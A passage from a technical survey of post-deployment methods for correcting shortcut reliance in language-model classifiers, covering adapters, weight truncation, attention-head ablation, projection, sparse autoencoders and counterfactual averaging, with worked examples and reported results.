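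Comparing different texts does not solve this problem. If both sentences are in the same batch, their masked versions have identical vectors, so "not good" is exactly as similar to its own masked version as to the other sentence's. The loss on these comparisons therefore can't push the two sentences apart. Comparisons with unrelated texts can preserve information about the topic, but they don't specifically require the model to preserve negation.

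Attribution may help if it selects mostly irrelevant tokens, but it can also select relevant ones such as "not". In the earlier "not bad" review, "not" supported the prediction more strongly than the actor's name did.

During ordinary training, a loss on labelled examples can counteract a consistency penalty that removes useful distinctions. If the model stopped distinguishing "not good" from "very good", it would make errors on the training examples, and the labelled loss would rise. A method without labels lacks this protection. A small adapter or a short training run limits how far the vectors can move, but it also limits how much the method can correct real shortcuts.

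In their abstract, Li and colleagues describe their aim as consistent representations regardless of individual tokens, with no exception for negation. Their method improved results on natural language inference, which suggests that it need not destroy the evidence the task requires. But the average could improve even if results worsened on examples where negation determines the label. Comparing accuracy on those examples before and after the correction would test this more directly.

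*Can Contrastive Learning Avoid Shortcut Solutions?* gives a further reason for caution, finding that contrastive training can suppress important predictive features. Making the comparisons harder improved the representation of some features but worsened that of others the model had previously represented well.

Suppressing the right token may not be enough either. In *Shortcut Learning in Safety*, Tasawong and Laosaengpha (2025) found that reducing the influence of shortcuts was insufficient for safeguard models that rely too heavily on particular keywords, and that robust models also needed training that promoted the intended features. Masking "bomb", for example, would not teach a model to recognise a dangerous request that uses no obvious keywords.

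Before training the adapter, a cautious holder could review the list of suspect tokens and remove negation words and other likely evidence. This would need no labels, but it would bring back some of the human judgement that an automatic method is meant to avoid. A fixed list would still mishandle tokens such as *Titanic*, whose role depends on context.

### Updating only when a score detects bias

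CAP-TTA also trains a LoRA adapter after deployment, but uses an external score to decide when the model needs correction. Shen, Ying and colleagues (2026) designed it to reduce biased or toxic output when generative language models write stories from unfamiliar prompts. In *Preconditioned Test-Time Adaptation for Out-of-Distribution Debiasing in Narrative Generation*, they tested it mainly on Qwen3-4B.

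In CAP-TTA, the model writes a story in segments, and a scoring function b(y) rates each segment y from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more biased text. CAP-TTA trains the adapter only when a segment's score exceeds a chosen threshold. It then takes a few training steps on a small set of safe texts to make the model more likely to produce similar text. It resets the adapter at the start of each new prompt.

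Shen and colleagues derive this from a simple target. Among all the models whose expected bias score is low enough, they look for the one whose output probabilities differ least from those of the original model p₀. The answer has the form

q(y) ∝ p₀(y) exp(−βb(y)),

where β controls the strength of the correction. With β = 2, a story with a bias score of 0.9 becomes about one-fifth as likely relative to a story with a score of 0.1. It is generally impractical to sample from this target directly, so CAP-TTA moves towards it by training on safe texts.

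A few training steps can easily be too large or point in an unhelpful direction. CAP-TTA therefore scales the update separately for each adapter weight:

φ_new = φ − αPg.

Here φ is the list of adapter weights, g is the gradient, α is the step size, and P reduces the step size for weights that strongly affect the model's output probabilities. Shen and colleagues calculate P in advance from general safe text. For example, if each step is divided by the weight's sensitivity plus 0.01, a weight with sensitivity 0.01 moves about 50 times as far as one with sensitivity 1 for the same gradient.

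A comparison of existing models motivated CAP-TTA, which updates a model during use. A debiased version of DeepSeek-R1-8B had a slightly lower bias score than the original on ordinary prompts (0.389 vs. 0.395) but a higher one on toxic prompts (0.471 vs. 0.454). With settings that prioritised safety, CAP-TTA matched the bias scores of leading self-correction methods and improved fluency by 12%. With settings that prioritised fluency, it reduced bias relative to the base model, but not significantly at the 5% level (p = 0.07).

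The threshold prevents unnecessary changes that updating on every batch can make. But CAP-TTA needs a score that identifies bad outputs and a collection of good examples, which a classifier's holder may not have. Bias in a story is at least partly visible in the text, but when a classifier wrongly labels a comment as toxic, its output is just the word "toxic" and a probability, which look the same as for a correct prediction.

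An equivalent score for a classifier would have to identify predictions that are probably wrong because of a shortcut. Low confidence won't work as a trigger, since classifiers often make shortcut errors with high confidence. The holder could instead trigger an update when masking a suspect token changes the prediction, but masking "not" in "not bad" would also change it, and "not" isn't a shortcut there. If the holder knew that "Muslim" was a shortcut in a toxicity classifier, such a trigger would be more reliable, because the prediction usually shouldn't change when that word is swapped for another identity term. The holder would still need examples with trustworthy labels, or another training signal, to determine which way the adapter should change the prediction.

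## Editing the weights or internal representations

Someone who has a model's weights can also correct it without training on new text, by changing the weights directly or by changing the vectors that pass through the model. These edits usually take much less computation than training. However, most have a setting that controls how much to remove, and the published results usually depend on choosing it with correct labels.

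### Truncating the fine-tuning update

Spectral truncation, the method of Sun and Troitskii, requires the weights of both the fine-tuned model and its base. For each weight matrix, it subtracts the base weights from the fine-tuned ones to get the update ΔW. Singular value decomposition then splits the update into components:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …, with σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …

Component i measures how much of the direction vᵢ an input vector contains, multiplies that amount by the strength σᵢ, and adds the result to the output along the direction uᵢ. The method keeps only the k strongest components and adds them to the base weights.

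Here is a small example, with semicolons separating the rows of each matrix:

[3 1; 1 3] = [2 2; 2 2] + [1 −1; −1 1].

The first component has strength 4 and the second has strength 2. If k = 1, only [2 2; 2 2] remains. The input (1, 1) still produces the same change, (4, 4). The input (1, −1) used to produce (2, −2) and now produces (0, 0), so the matrix gives the same output for it as the base model did. If (1, −1) stands for an identity term and (1, 1) for insulting language, truncation has removed the shortcut and kept the task, but if the two are swapped, it has kept the shortcut and removed the task.

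Sun and Troitskii fully fine-tuned two sizes of Qwen2.5 (0.5 and 7 billion weights) and Gemma 3 1B on CivilComments, MNLI, FEVER (checking claims against evidence) and QQP (recognising duplicate questions). They then kept between 5% and 90% of the components and measured the gap in accuracy between examples where the shortcut helps and examples where it misleads. For each model and dataset, they reported the largest reduction in this gap with a loss of less than 2 points of accuracy.

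The reductions ranged from 23% for Gemma on MNLI to 68% for the smaller Qwen model on CivilComments, and 11 of the 12 were above 30%. The 68% reduction is about threefold, less than the reduction of up to fivefold claimed in the abstract for CivilComments. The best results came from keeping 5% to 20% of the components.

Truncation uses no labels, but choosing k this way does. Sun and Troitskii used evaluation sets balanced across groups, which require both correct labels and shortcut labels. They also chose the best setting and reported its results on the same data, so the results are probably somewhat better than they would be on new data. Someone without labels could fix the share in advance, perhaps at 20%. Going much lower is risky because at 5% some models moved so close to the base that the gap changed sign.

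Two controls suggest that the order of the components matters. Keeping the smallest components instead of the largest made accuracy collapse faster than the gap shrank, and keeping a random selection gave results in between. The method still discards much of the update, since it takes 73% to 78% of the components to account for 90% of the update's total squared strength, so it also moves the model back towards its base.

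In the film-review experiment where a marker perfectly predicted the label, the initial gap was about 83 points. Keeping 20% of the components removed only about a quarter of the gap, while keeping 5% cut it to about 4 points by nearly restoring the base model. The strengths of the components looked almost the same as on the other datasets, so someone holding the model can't tell from the strengths alone whether the update contains anything besides a shortcut.

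Models fine-tuned with LoRA adapters may not benefit from truncation. Sun and Troitskii trained adapters of rank 16 to 256 on CivilComments, and none matched the accuracy of full fine-tuning while reducing the gap. They argue that a limited rank forces the task and the shortcut into the same few components, so there is no separate tail to remove. But they compared LoRA training with truncating a full update, and did not truncate the LoRA updates themselves.

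All three models were generative, and the results may not carry over to encoders. An instruction-tuned model can often classify a review before any fine-tuning, so moving it back towards its base leaves a working classifier. BERT's base model has no classification layer trained for the task. If the encoder's update were truncated, the existing classification layer would receive vectors unlike those it was trained on, so accuracy might fall after much less truncation.

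### When the shortcut is the largest component

Other work reaches the opposite conclusion about where the shortcut is. Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, prove that under certain assumptions the strongest component of a LoRA update is the shortcut. They assume that the shortcut pushes the weights in the same direction in every training example, that the task spreads over many directions, and that the pretrained model finds the link between shortcut and task surprising. Leaving out a term that shrinks as the training set grows, their bound is

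|u₁ · u_S| · |v₁ · v_S| ≥ 1 − 2t/(s√r).

Here u_S and v_S are the shortcut's true directions, s is the average strength of its gradient, t is the size of the task's average gradient, and r is the number of directions the task spreads over. If s is 10 times t and r is 25, the left side is at least 0.96, so the strongest component is almost exactly the shortcut. If s is a quarter of t, the bound is −0.6, which is too low to be informative.

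Gilligan-Lee and colleagues tested this on generative models, including one with 1.5 billion weights that they fine-tuned on bad medical advice. The shortcut was a harmful persona that also appeared in answers to unrelated questions. Removing the strongest component's output direction from the model's internal vectors during use cut harmful answers from 2.7% to 0.3%. But the model refused to answer 65 of 800 questions, and its score for following the style of the medical training data fell from 2.28 to 1.18 out of 5. Their preferred method avoids this damage by preventing the model from learning along that direction, but it requires repeating the fine-tuning, so it can't be used without the training data.

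The two results do not necessarily conflict. Sun and Troitskii fully fine-tuned classifiers on data with naturally occurring shortcuts, which often had many exceptions, whereas every example in the medical data carried the persona. But someone who has never seen the training data doesn't know which case applies, and removing the wrong components of the update would keep the shortcut and discard much of what the model learned about the task. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues suggest inspecting the strongest components and judging them with subject knowledge. For a text encoder, this could mean finding the deployment texts whose internal vectors align most closely with v₁ and checking what they have in common.

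### Switching off attention heads

A smaller edit changes only the parts of the model through which the shortcut affects the prediction. Each transformer layer contains several attention heads. For each token, a head assigns weights to the available tokens, then adds a transformed weighted average of their vectors to that token's own vector.

*Short-circuiting Shortcuts* introduces head-based token attribution, which measures how much each token affects the prediction through particular attention heads. The experiments used GPT-2, a generative model, to classify film reviews by answering "A" for negative and "B" for positive. About 0.3% of the training reviews contained a planted shortcut, either an actor's name that appeared only in positive reviews or another that appeared only in negative ones.

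The method first selects every head whose output changes the difference between the two labels' scores by more than a chosen threshold. It then scores token i as

Σ (attention to token i) × (label difference in what the head copies from token i),

summing over the selected heads. Suppose a head gives an actor's name 60% of its attention, and what it copies from the name favours "positive" by 5. The name then gets 0.6 × 5 = 3. If the word "dull" gets 10% of the attention and favours "negative" by 4, it gets −0.4. The calculation takes one pass through the model and uses no labels or gradients.

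In these models, the selected heads responded mostly to names. Switching them off had the following effect on accuracy.

| Correct label | Name in the review | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Original actor | 82.5% | 82.2% |
| Positive | Actor linked to negative reviews | 62.9% | 81.4% |
| Negative | Original actor | 72.5% | 73.1% |
| Negative | Actor linked to positive reviews | 31.6% | 61.8% |

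The average drop caused by a misleading name shrank from about 30 points to 6, with almost no change on the original reviews. The correction was incomplete for negative reviews, where a misleading name still caused a drop of 11 points. Part of the shortcut probably ran through other parts of the model. In a separate test, copying the activity of the main heads and the first feed-forward layer reproduced only 57% to 69% of a name's effect.

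As with other attribution methods, valid words such as "good" also scored high. In another classifier, the selected heads might carry mostly valid evidence, so the model's holder should check which tokens the heads respond to before switching them off.

A head's effect is also harder to trace to a particular word in an encoder like BERT than in GPT-2, because a token in BERT can draw on the whole text rather than only on earlier tokens. By the last layers, the vector at a name's position may contain information about the rest of the sentence, so a head that uses this vector may not be using the name at all.

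The best evidence from an encoder comes from Khan, P and Shaik (2026), in *Deneb-Vritra*. They studied Laya, a classifier built on the encoder ModernBERT-large, which chooses between options that each have a name and a description. To test whether the model relies on the names or the descriptions, they moved the names onto the wrong descriptions. On a sample of 320 questions, their fine-tuned version of Laya chose the option with the correct name and the wrong description 66.9% of the time.

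Laya reads each option's score from a marker token in front of the option. When Khan and colleagues blocked attention from each marker to its option's name in layers 14 to 17 of 28, the model followed the name only 16.2% of the time, and accuracy with the original names stayed at about 90%. Switching off individual heads would have been much less effective, since the most influential one changed the result by only 8.8 points.

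Khan and colleagues chose the layers through experiments on labelled questions, after wrongly predicting that the relevant layers would be in the first third of the network. The questions were synthetic, and the input format shows exactly which tokens are the name, so the shortcut is much easier to block than one that can occur anywhere in a comment.

Khan and colleagues also found that retraining can hide a shortcut without removing it. They fine-tuned another version on data with randomised names, which cut its use of the name shortcut to 10.9% on the full set of 951 questions. But when they blocked attention to the descriptions in models trained this way, the rate rose to 56–58%. These models could still use the names but normally gave the descriptions more weight.

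### Removing a direction named by a language model

TACT removes shortcut directions from a model's vectors by projection. For one direction v of any length, the formula is

x′ = x − [(x · v)/(v · v)] v.

RoboShot, an earlier method, uses the same projection but gets its directions from a language model's description of the task. Adila, Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Zero-Shot Robustification of Zero-Shot Models*, designed it for models that classify an input by comparing its vector with the vectors of written class names. RoboShot needs a description of the task, a language model to question, and access to the classifier's vectors. It has three steps:

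1. Ask the language model for spurious differences between the classes. For waterbirds and landbirds, it might answer "water background" and "land background". The difference between the vectors of the two phrases is a harmful direction v, and projection removes it.
2. Ask for real differences, such as a short or long beak, and compute a helpful direction u in the same way. Increase the input's component along u by adding [(x′ · u)/(u · u)] u.
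3. Choose the class whose vector has the highest dot product with the result.

Adila and colleagues illustrate this with a picture of a landbird over water. The picture's vector is (0.7, 0.3), where the first number measures water and the second measures landbird features. The class vectors are (0.4, −0.6) for waterbird and (−0.4, 0.6) for landbird, so the scores are 0.10 and −0.10 and the model misclassifies the picture as a waterbird. Removing (0.9, 0.1), an imperfect estimate of the water direction, changes the picture's vector to about (−0.02, 0.22). Landbird then wins with a score of 0.14.

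The result depends on the quality of the direction. If the phrases had produced (0.5, 0.5), which mixes background and bird equally, the projection would give (0.2, −0.2). The waterbird score would rise to 0.20, making the error worse.

RoboShot raised worst-group accuracy by 15.98% on average across nine image and text tasks, with little loss of overall accuracy. Its projection needs no labels, but an optional step that trains a projection matrix on unlabelled data uses about 100 labelled examples for validation.

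A fine-tuned BERT classifier has no vectors for written class names, but the model's holder could apply the same projection to its vector z before the final layer. This would be a new use of the method, and fine-tuning may already have mixed the shortcut with valid evidence. In the biased Amazon model described earlier, the nearest neighbours of "movie" included "flawed" and "disappointing", so a direction computed from "movie" would also represent criticism, and removing it would discard valid evidence.

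### Correcting the answer from its path through the layers

Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026), in *Trajectory-Guided Steering*, avoid having to find a shortcut direction. Their method changes the scores of the possible answers, based on how the model's preference develops from layer to layer. They tested it mainly on Llama 3.1 8B, a generative model, which answered questions about whether a patient's discharge summary showed each of 16 diseases. For a yes-or-no question, the method works as follows:

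1. Apply the model's output layer to the last token's vector at every layer. The margin m at a layer is the score for "yes" minus the score for "no".
2. Compare an early margin mₑ, taken just before the model first becomes much more certain, with the last layer's margin m_l.
3. If they have different signs, leave the answer alone. If they have the same sign and the margin has grown in size by more than a threshold τ, set the correction e to mₑ. Otherwise set e to −mₑ when mₑ is positive and to 0 when it is negative.
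4. While the model generates its answer, add αe to the score for "yes" and subtract it from the score for "no". The margin changes by 2αe.

With τ and α both at 0.5, the method would move the answer towards "yes" by 1 if the early margin were 1 and the late margin were 3. If the late margin were only 1.2, the method would move the answer towards "no" by 1.

The corrections fixed 17.7% of errors and broke 1.3% of correct answers. Because there were many more correct answers than errors, about two errors were fixed for each new one. Before the corrections, changing the patient's stated gender changed the answer in 25.1% of cases, although gender was irrelevant to the diagnosis. That share fell to 21.5% overall and from 53.5% to 38.0% for hypertension, but it rose by more than 3 points for two of the diseases.

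The method doesn't require training data or a named shortcut. Sakib and colleagues used labelled examples to choose α and τ, but they reached the same conclusions when they chose them on a separate 30% of the data.

The method would probably do much less for a BERT-style classifier. A generative model's written answer can differ from the preference in its last layer before it starts writing, and many of the corrections depend on this difference. In an ordinary classifier, the last layer's margin determines the label, so strengthening a preference without changing its sign can't change the label. The only remaining correction would be to turn some positive predictions negative.

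### Using a sparse autoencoder with a few shortcut labels

A single internal number often responds to several unrelated features, so setting it to zero may remove useful evidence along with a shortcut. A sparse autoencoder is a small network meant to separate these features. It converts a vector into a longer one with few active entries, then reconstructs the original from those entries. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes one for a news-topic classifier. It turns each token's 768 numbers into 6,144, of which only 8 can be active at once.

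Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues presented *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders* at a conference in April 2026. To correct a shortcut, they train a sparse autoencoder on vectors from just before the classifier's final layer. They then measure how closely each entry in the autoencoder's encoding correlates with the presence of the shortcut in a small labelled sample, set the 1% with the highest correlations to zero, and pass the reconstructed vector to the unchanged final layer.

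They tested this only on image classifiers. In one dataset, the shortcut was a coloured bandage that appeared mostly beside benign skin tumours, and in the other it was the background in photos of birds. The table compares the method's worst-group accuracy with that of last-layer retraining, with both using 25 labelled images per group.

| Dataset and model | Original | Sparse autoencoder | Last-layer retraining |
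|---|---|---|---|
| Skin tumours, ResNet50 | 33.5% | 74.9% | 20.6% |
| Skin tumours, AlexNet | 38.6% | 52.8% | 47.0% |
| Waterbirds, ResNet50 | 67.9% | 83.3% | 78.4% |
| Waterbirds, AlexNet | 20.2% | 41.2% | 58.4% |

The labels can come from a single class. When the labelled images showed only benign tumours, some with bandages and some without, ResNet50 still reached a worst-group accuracy of 74.3%. This would help a holder who can easily collect harmless comments that mention an identity but finds few toxic ones. More labels made little difference to ResNet50 but helped last-layer retraining, which reached 73.0% on the tumours with 200 images per group.

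Ahsan and colleagues trained the autoencoder on vectors from the classifier's training data. Deployment text could replace that data, but the autoencoder might not learn to separate features that have become rare in the deployment text.

There is a standard test of this kind for text. It trains a classifier on data where, for example, gender predicts profession, then sets the autoencoder entries linked to gender to zero. *AbsTopK* (2025) gives the score as

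(A_after − A_before)/(A_oracle − A_before),

where A_oracle is the accuracy of a reference classifier. If removing the entries raises accuracy from 60% to 75% and the reference reaches 90%, the score is 0.5. *Aligned Training* (2026) uses this test on autoencoders for two generative models, Pythia 160M and Gemma 2 2B, and finds that the way the autoencoder was trained affects how well it isolates the shortcut. The test fits a new classifier to the autoencoder's entries, so it does not show whether the method can separate features in an encoder that fine-tuning has already changed.

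### When the shortcut can be separated from the task

All of these edits work best if the model represents the shortcut separately from the evidence. Singh (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, proposes a way to measure this. He trains one simple linear classifier, or probe, to predict the task label from the model's vectors and another to predict the shortcut. The entanglement of the two is the absolute cosine similarity of their weight vectors:

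E = |w_task · w_shortcut| / (‖w_task‖ ‖w_shortcut‖).

If E is 0, the shortcut and task directions are perpendicular, and removing the shortcut direction leaves the task direction intact. In general, the removal leaves √(1 − E²) of the task direction's length, which is 96% if E is 0.28 but only 44% if E is 0.9.

Singh fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B as classifiers on data with one of three shortcuts. In the first, negative film reviews were in capitals and positive ones in lower case. In the second, negative and positive reviews started with different speaker labels. The third was word overlap in MNLI. Putting the capitalisation shortcut in 99% of the training reviews lowered Llama's accuracy on unmodified reviews from 93.2% to 49.0%, and Gemma's from 91.8% to 60.2%.

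He then tried to reduce entanglement by adding a penalty during fine-tuning, which someone without the training data can't do. These runs used more training examples, so their starting accuracies differ. The table gives accuracy on film reviews without the shortcut, or on balanced MNLI data.

| Shortcut | Model | Ordinary training | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalisation | Llama | 69.6% | 79.6% |
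| Capitalisation | Gemma | 61.2% | 71.2% |
| Word overlap | Llama | 80.2% | 90.2% |
| Word overlap | Gemma | 81.3% | 91.3% |
| Speaker label | Llama | 86.0% | 85.8% |
| Speaker label | Gemma | 88.2% | 88.0% |

Singh attributes this to the speaker label already being separate from the task. In these runs, the label's entanglement with the task was below 0.01 even without the penalty, compared with 0.28 and 0.23 for capitalisation. The size of the gains needs independent confirmation because all four are exactly 10.0 points, which would be a surprising coincidence across two models and two tasks.

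A shortcut with low entanglement can still be harmful. In earlier runs with less training data, the speaker label caused a gap of about 30 points between Llama's accuracy with and without the shortcut, twice the gap for word overlap. A classifier's final layer can give weight to the speaker label even when the label's direction is perpendicular to the task direction. Projection might work particularly well in that case because it would remove little valid evidence, but Singh did not test it.

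Measuring only one pair of directions can also make separation look easier than it is. By the formula above, even an entanglement of 0.28 would leave most of the task direction intact. But Joshi and colleagues needed about 300 rounds of removing directions to suppress word overlap in RoBERTa, and accuracy fell. A necessary feature such as overlap or negation may share many directions with the evidence, and two linear probes measure only one of them.

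Someone who has the model and can name the shortcut could estimate entanglement without task labels by comparing two directions. The difference between the rows for two labels in the final layer's matrix W gives the direction that separates those labels. A probe trained on pairs of texts that differ only in the shortcut gives the shortcut's direction. High similarity between the two would suggest that the classifier relies on the feature, but the word "not" could also score high in a classifier that uses it correctly.

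## Rewriting the input when the shortcut can be named

Someone who can name the shortcut can correct for it by changing the input text instead of the model. They write one version of the text for each value of the shortcut, run the classifier on every version and average its predictions. For a biography where gender is the shortcut, that means one version about a woman and one about a man. Matton and colleagues call this counterfactual test-time augmentation (CTTA). It needs no training data, correct labels or access to the weights, but it does need an editor, usually a second language model, that can change the shortcut and leave the rest of the text alone. CTTA corrects only the named shortcut, so the user has to find it first, for example by looking for suspect tokens.

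### Averaging over every version

For a text x, the corrected prediction is

f(x) = Σ w_s M(x_s), summing over the shortcut's values s.

Here x_s is the version of the text with shortcut value s, M(x_s) is the probability the model gives to label 1, and the weights w_s add up to 1. If two biographies differ only in gender, a perfect editor produces the same two versions from each, so both biographies get the same prediction if the weights don't depend on the original gender.

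Matton and colleagues assume that the label determines the label-relevant content, such as the duties that a biography describes, and that this content and the shortcut together determine the text. The label and the shortcut may be correlated in training, but within a label the content is unrelated to the shortcut, so biographies of male and female paralegals describe the same kinds of duties. They also assume that every shortcut value occurs with both labels in training and that the model's probabilities match the training data exactly. Finally, they assume that only how often each shortcut value occurs within each label may change after training.

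Under these assumptions, the best prediction that ignores the shortcut is q, the probability of label 1 given the content alone. The model's own prediction differs from q in a simple way. The log-odds of a probability p are log(p/(1 − p)), and Bayes' rule gives

log-odds of M(x_s) = log-odds of q + λ(s), where λ(s) = log [P(s | Y = 1)/P(s | Y = 0)].

The shortcut thus adds the same amount to the log-odds of every text that has the value s, whatever the text says.

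Suppose that in training 95% of paralegals and 5% of attorneys are women, and label 1 is paralegal. Then λ is log 19, or 2.94, for women and −2.94 for men. If the content alone implies a 0.70 chance of paralegal, the odds are 2.33. The female version of the biography multiplies these odds by 19, giving a probability of 0.98, and the male version divides them by 19, giving 0.11. Without a correction, the prediction is whichever of these matches the subject's gender. Averaging the two probabilities with equal weights gives 0.54 for both versions.

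The average returns to 0.70 if each version is weighted by the probability that a training text with this content has that version's shortcut value. The weight is 0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.05 = 0.68 for the female version and 0.32 for the male version, so the weighted average is 0.68 × 0.98 + 0.32 × 0.11 = 0.70. Here are the same calculations for two other biographies.

| Chance of paralegal from content alone | Female version | Male version | Equal weights | Optimal weight of the female version |
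|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.89 | 0.02 | 0.46 | 0.32 |
| 0.70 | 0.98 | 0.11 | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| 0.95 | 0.997 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.91 |

Equal weights, like any fixed weights, put the three biographies in the right order, because the prediction for every version rises with q and so their average does too. But the probabilities are wrong. In this example, equal weights pull them all towards 0.5, and a biography that should get 0.95 gets 0.75.

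The optimal weights depend on the 95% and the 5%, which are proportions in the training data. The holder can measure how far the model's log-odds move between the two versions (5.89 here), but other proportions produce the same gap. For example, the gap would also be 5.89 if 361 of every 362 paralegals and half of the attorneys had been women. Given predictions of 0.98 and 0.11, the correct prediction from the content alone would then be 0.96, not 0.70. This is an example of the general result that a model and unlabelled text are not enough to recover what matters about the training data.

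Averaging the log-odds instead of the probabilities gives exactly 0.70 in the first case, because the shifts for women and men are equal and opposite. In the second case it would still give 0.70, but the right answer is 0.96.

### Weights from the model's own text probabilities

A generative language model offers a way round this if its fine-tuning covered the texts as well as the labels. Such a model can also calculate the probability of a whole text, by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. If women were common among paralegals in training, the model should find the female version of a paralegal's biography more probable than the male one. Model-weighted CTTA makes each version's weight proportional to its probability:

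w_s = L(x_s) / Σ L(x_s′), summing over all shortcut values s′,

where L is the probability of the text. These weights are optimal if L matches the training distribution and the versions differ in probability only because of the shortcut.

The second condition is easy to violate. Suppose the editor adds one unnecessary word to the female version in the example, and the model gives that word a probability of 1 in 100. The female version's weight falls from 0.68 to 0.02, and the prediction falls from 0.70 to 0.13.

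Matton and colleagues therefore developed Select-CTTA, which uses the model's own weights only if they pass three tests on a batch of unlabelled texts. If any test fails, it uses equal weights for the whole batch.

1. **Shortcut strength.** For each pair of shortcut values, the procedure averages the difference in the model's log-odds between the two versions of each text. The largest average must be at least 0.5. Below that, the choice of weights matters little. A shift of 0.5 in log-odds would move a prediction of 0.70 no further than 0.59 or 0.79.
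2. **Weight collapse.** The median weight of any one version must not exceed 0.8. If the female version gets nearly all the weight in most texts, the likely cause is that the editor writes more natural female versions, or that the model finds texts about women more probable in general. The procedure repeats this check within the pair of values that differ most in the first test.
3. **Alignment.** The weights should follow the content. In the table above, the optimal weight of the female version rises from 0.32 to 0.91 as the content points more strongly to paralegal. The procedure ranks the texts by this weight and by their average log-odds across versions, and requires a rank correlation of at least 0.5.

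The tests favour equal weights because, in theory, using equal weights when the model's weights were correct harms only the probabilities, while using incorrect weights can also harm the ranking. The second test can reject correct weights when one label is much more common than the other. For example, if 90% of the biographies are about attorneys, the male version should get a high weight in most of them. Matton and colleagues suggest a higher threshold in such cases, which requires some knowledge of how common the labels are.

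### Results on reversed test sets

The experiments used six generative models from the Gemma 3, Mistral and Qwen2.5 families, with 1.5 to 12 billion weights. One task was to tell attorneys from paralegals in short biographies, with the same 95% and 5% proportions as in the example. The other was to judge whether a solution to a maths problem was correct. Each solution ended with a sentence giving an opinion of it. "I think this solution is incorrect" followed 95% of the incorrect solutions and 5% of the correct ones. The rest were split equally between a sentence that called the solution correct and one that expressed uncertainty. The test sets reversed these proportions.

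AUROC measures the quality of the ranking, and expected calibration error (ECE) measures the quality of the probabilities. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen text with label 1 gets a higher score than a randomly chosen text with label 0. A perfect ranking has an AUROC of 1, random guessing gives 0.5, and a value near 0 means that the ranking is almost exactly backwards. To calculate ECE, *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) sorts the predictions into bins of equal width and compares the average prediction in each bin with how often the predicted outcome occurred. The ECE is the average gap, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin. If 100 biographies each get a predicted probability of 0.54 of being about a paralegal, and 70 of them are, the gap is 0.16.

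The table gives results, averaged over the six models, for fine-tuning that trained the models only to predict the label.

| Method | Occupation, AUROC | Occupation, ECE | Maths, AUROC | Maths, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.378 | 0.506 | 0.077 | 0.893 |
| Equal weights | 0.945 | 0.151 | 0.676 | 0.155 |
| Weights from text probabilities | 0.814 | 0.229 | 0.654 | 0.315 |
| Fine-tuning on balanced data instead | 0.945 | 0.078 | 0.791 | 0.066 |

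Select-CTTA always chose equal weights here. On occupation, the corrected model ranked examples as well as models fine-tuned on data where gender did not predict the label, but its probabilities were less reliable. On maths, a gap remained. Training does little to teach a model to check solutions when it can predict most labels from one sentence, and averaging over opinions cannot add that skill.

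The maths predictions were also less useful than their ranking suggests. With equal weights and the usual threshold of 0.5, only 52.1% of the predicted labels were right on a test set where half the solutions were correct, compared with 71.5% after balanced training. The formula for λ suggests that this happened because two of the three opinion sentences mostly accompanied correct solutions in training, so two of the three versions push the prediction towards "correct". A solution whose content implies a 0.50 chance of being correct gets an average of 0.65. By this calculation, every solution with a chance above about 0.13 would be labelled correct. In the occupation task, the two shifts cancel at 0.5, and accuracy was 86.8%, slightly above the 86.3% after balanced training.

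When fine-tuning also trained the models to predict the text itself, weights based on text probabilities did better than equal weights. AUROC was 0.930 against 0.913 on occupation and 0.745 against 0.700 on maths, where balanced training reached 0.688. ECE on occupation fell from 0.176 to 0.051. Select-CTTA usually chose these weights without any information about how the models had been trained. Matton and colleagues suggest that the weights act as a second prediction of the label, since the models assign a higher probability to a text when its opinion sentence agrees with its content.

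Models without fine-tuning gained less on occupation, where AUROC rose from 0.762 to 0.792 with equal weights. These models relied less on gender to begin with, as shown by their AUROC of only 0.814 even on a test set where the stereotype held. On maths they already followed the user's opinion closely, and the correction raised AUROC from 0.113 to 0.609.

Correcting a shortcut that still works lowers performance. On test sets with the same proportions as the training data, equal weights lowered the AUROC of the models trained only on labels from 0.992 to 0.945 on occupation and from 0.964 to 0.676 on maths. The correction makes sense only if the holder expects the correlation to weaken or reverse, or objects to its use on other grounds.

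The occupation test was also favourable to the method. The source data contained few male paralegals, so Matton and colleagues created most of the reversed test set with the same editor that the correction uses. By their reported counts, the editor had changed the gender in at least 456 of the 582 biographies. They also kept only paralegal biographies that the editor could turn into both a male and a female version. Real biographies that are hard to edit this way would probably give worse results. In another test with a weaker shortcut (75% instead of 95%), equal weights reached only 0.886 on occupation after training on labels alone, compared with 0.947 for balanced training. The theory does not predict a worse result for a weaker shortcut. Each setting had only one training run per model, so some of the differences may be chance.

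### Sampling versions or deleting the shortcut

*Test-Time Fairness and Robustness in Large Language Models* (Cotta and Maddison, 2024) introduces a similar method, Out-of-Context prompting, in which one language model both edits and classifies the text. In each round, the model rewrites the text to hide the shortcut, rewrites it again to add a randomly chosen value of it, and predicts the label. The final answer is the majority vote over the rounds, of which there are usually three.

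The method aims for stratified invariance, which means that within each group of comparable texts, such as all biographies of nurses, predictions should have the same distribution whatever value of the shortcut someone assigned. This is weaker than requiring the prediction for each individual text to stay the same. The method reduced the largest difference in positive predictions within a group, for example between men and women, in 23 of 27 combinations of model and task, which included toxic comments and biographies. The best of six prompts that told the model to be fair, or to avoid illegal discrimination, reduced the difference in 14. The prediction score (macro F1) changed by no more than 0.05 on average, but fell by 0.10 for GPT-4-turbo on toxic comments.

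Matton and colleagues ran Out-of-Context prompting on their models without fine-tuning. It reached an AUROC of 0.777 on occupation and 0.552 on maths, compared with 0.792 and 0.609 for equal weights. Random sampling may explain part of the difference. With two genders and three rounds, a quarter of the biographies get three versions of the same gender, and with three opinions, 78% of the solutions miss at least one opinion. The quality of the edits also differed. For CTTA, Claude Opus, a much larger model, wrote the gender edits, and the maths edits replaced one fixed sentence with another. For Out-of-Context prompting, the small models under test did all the rewriting.

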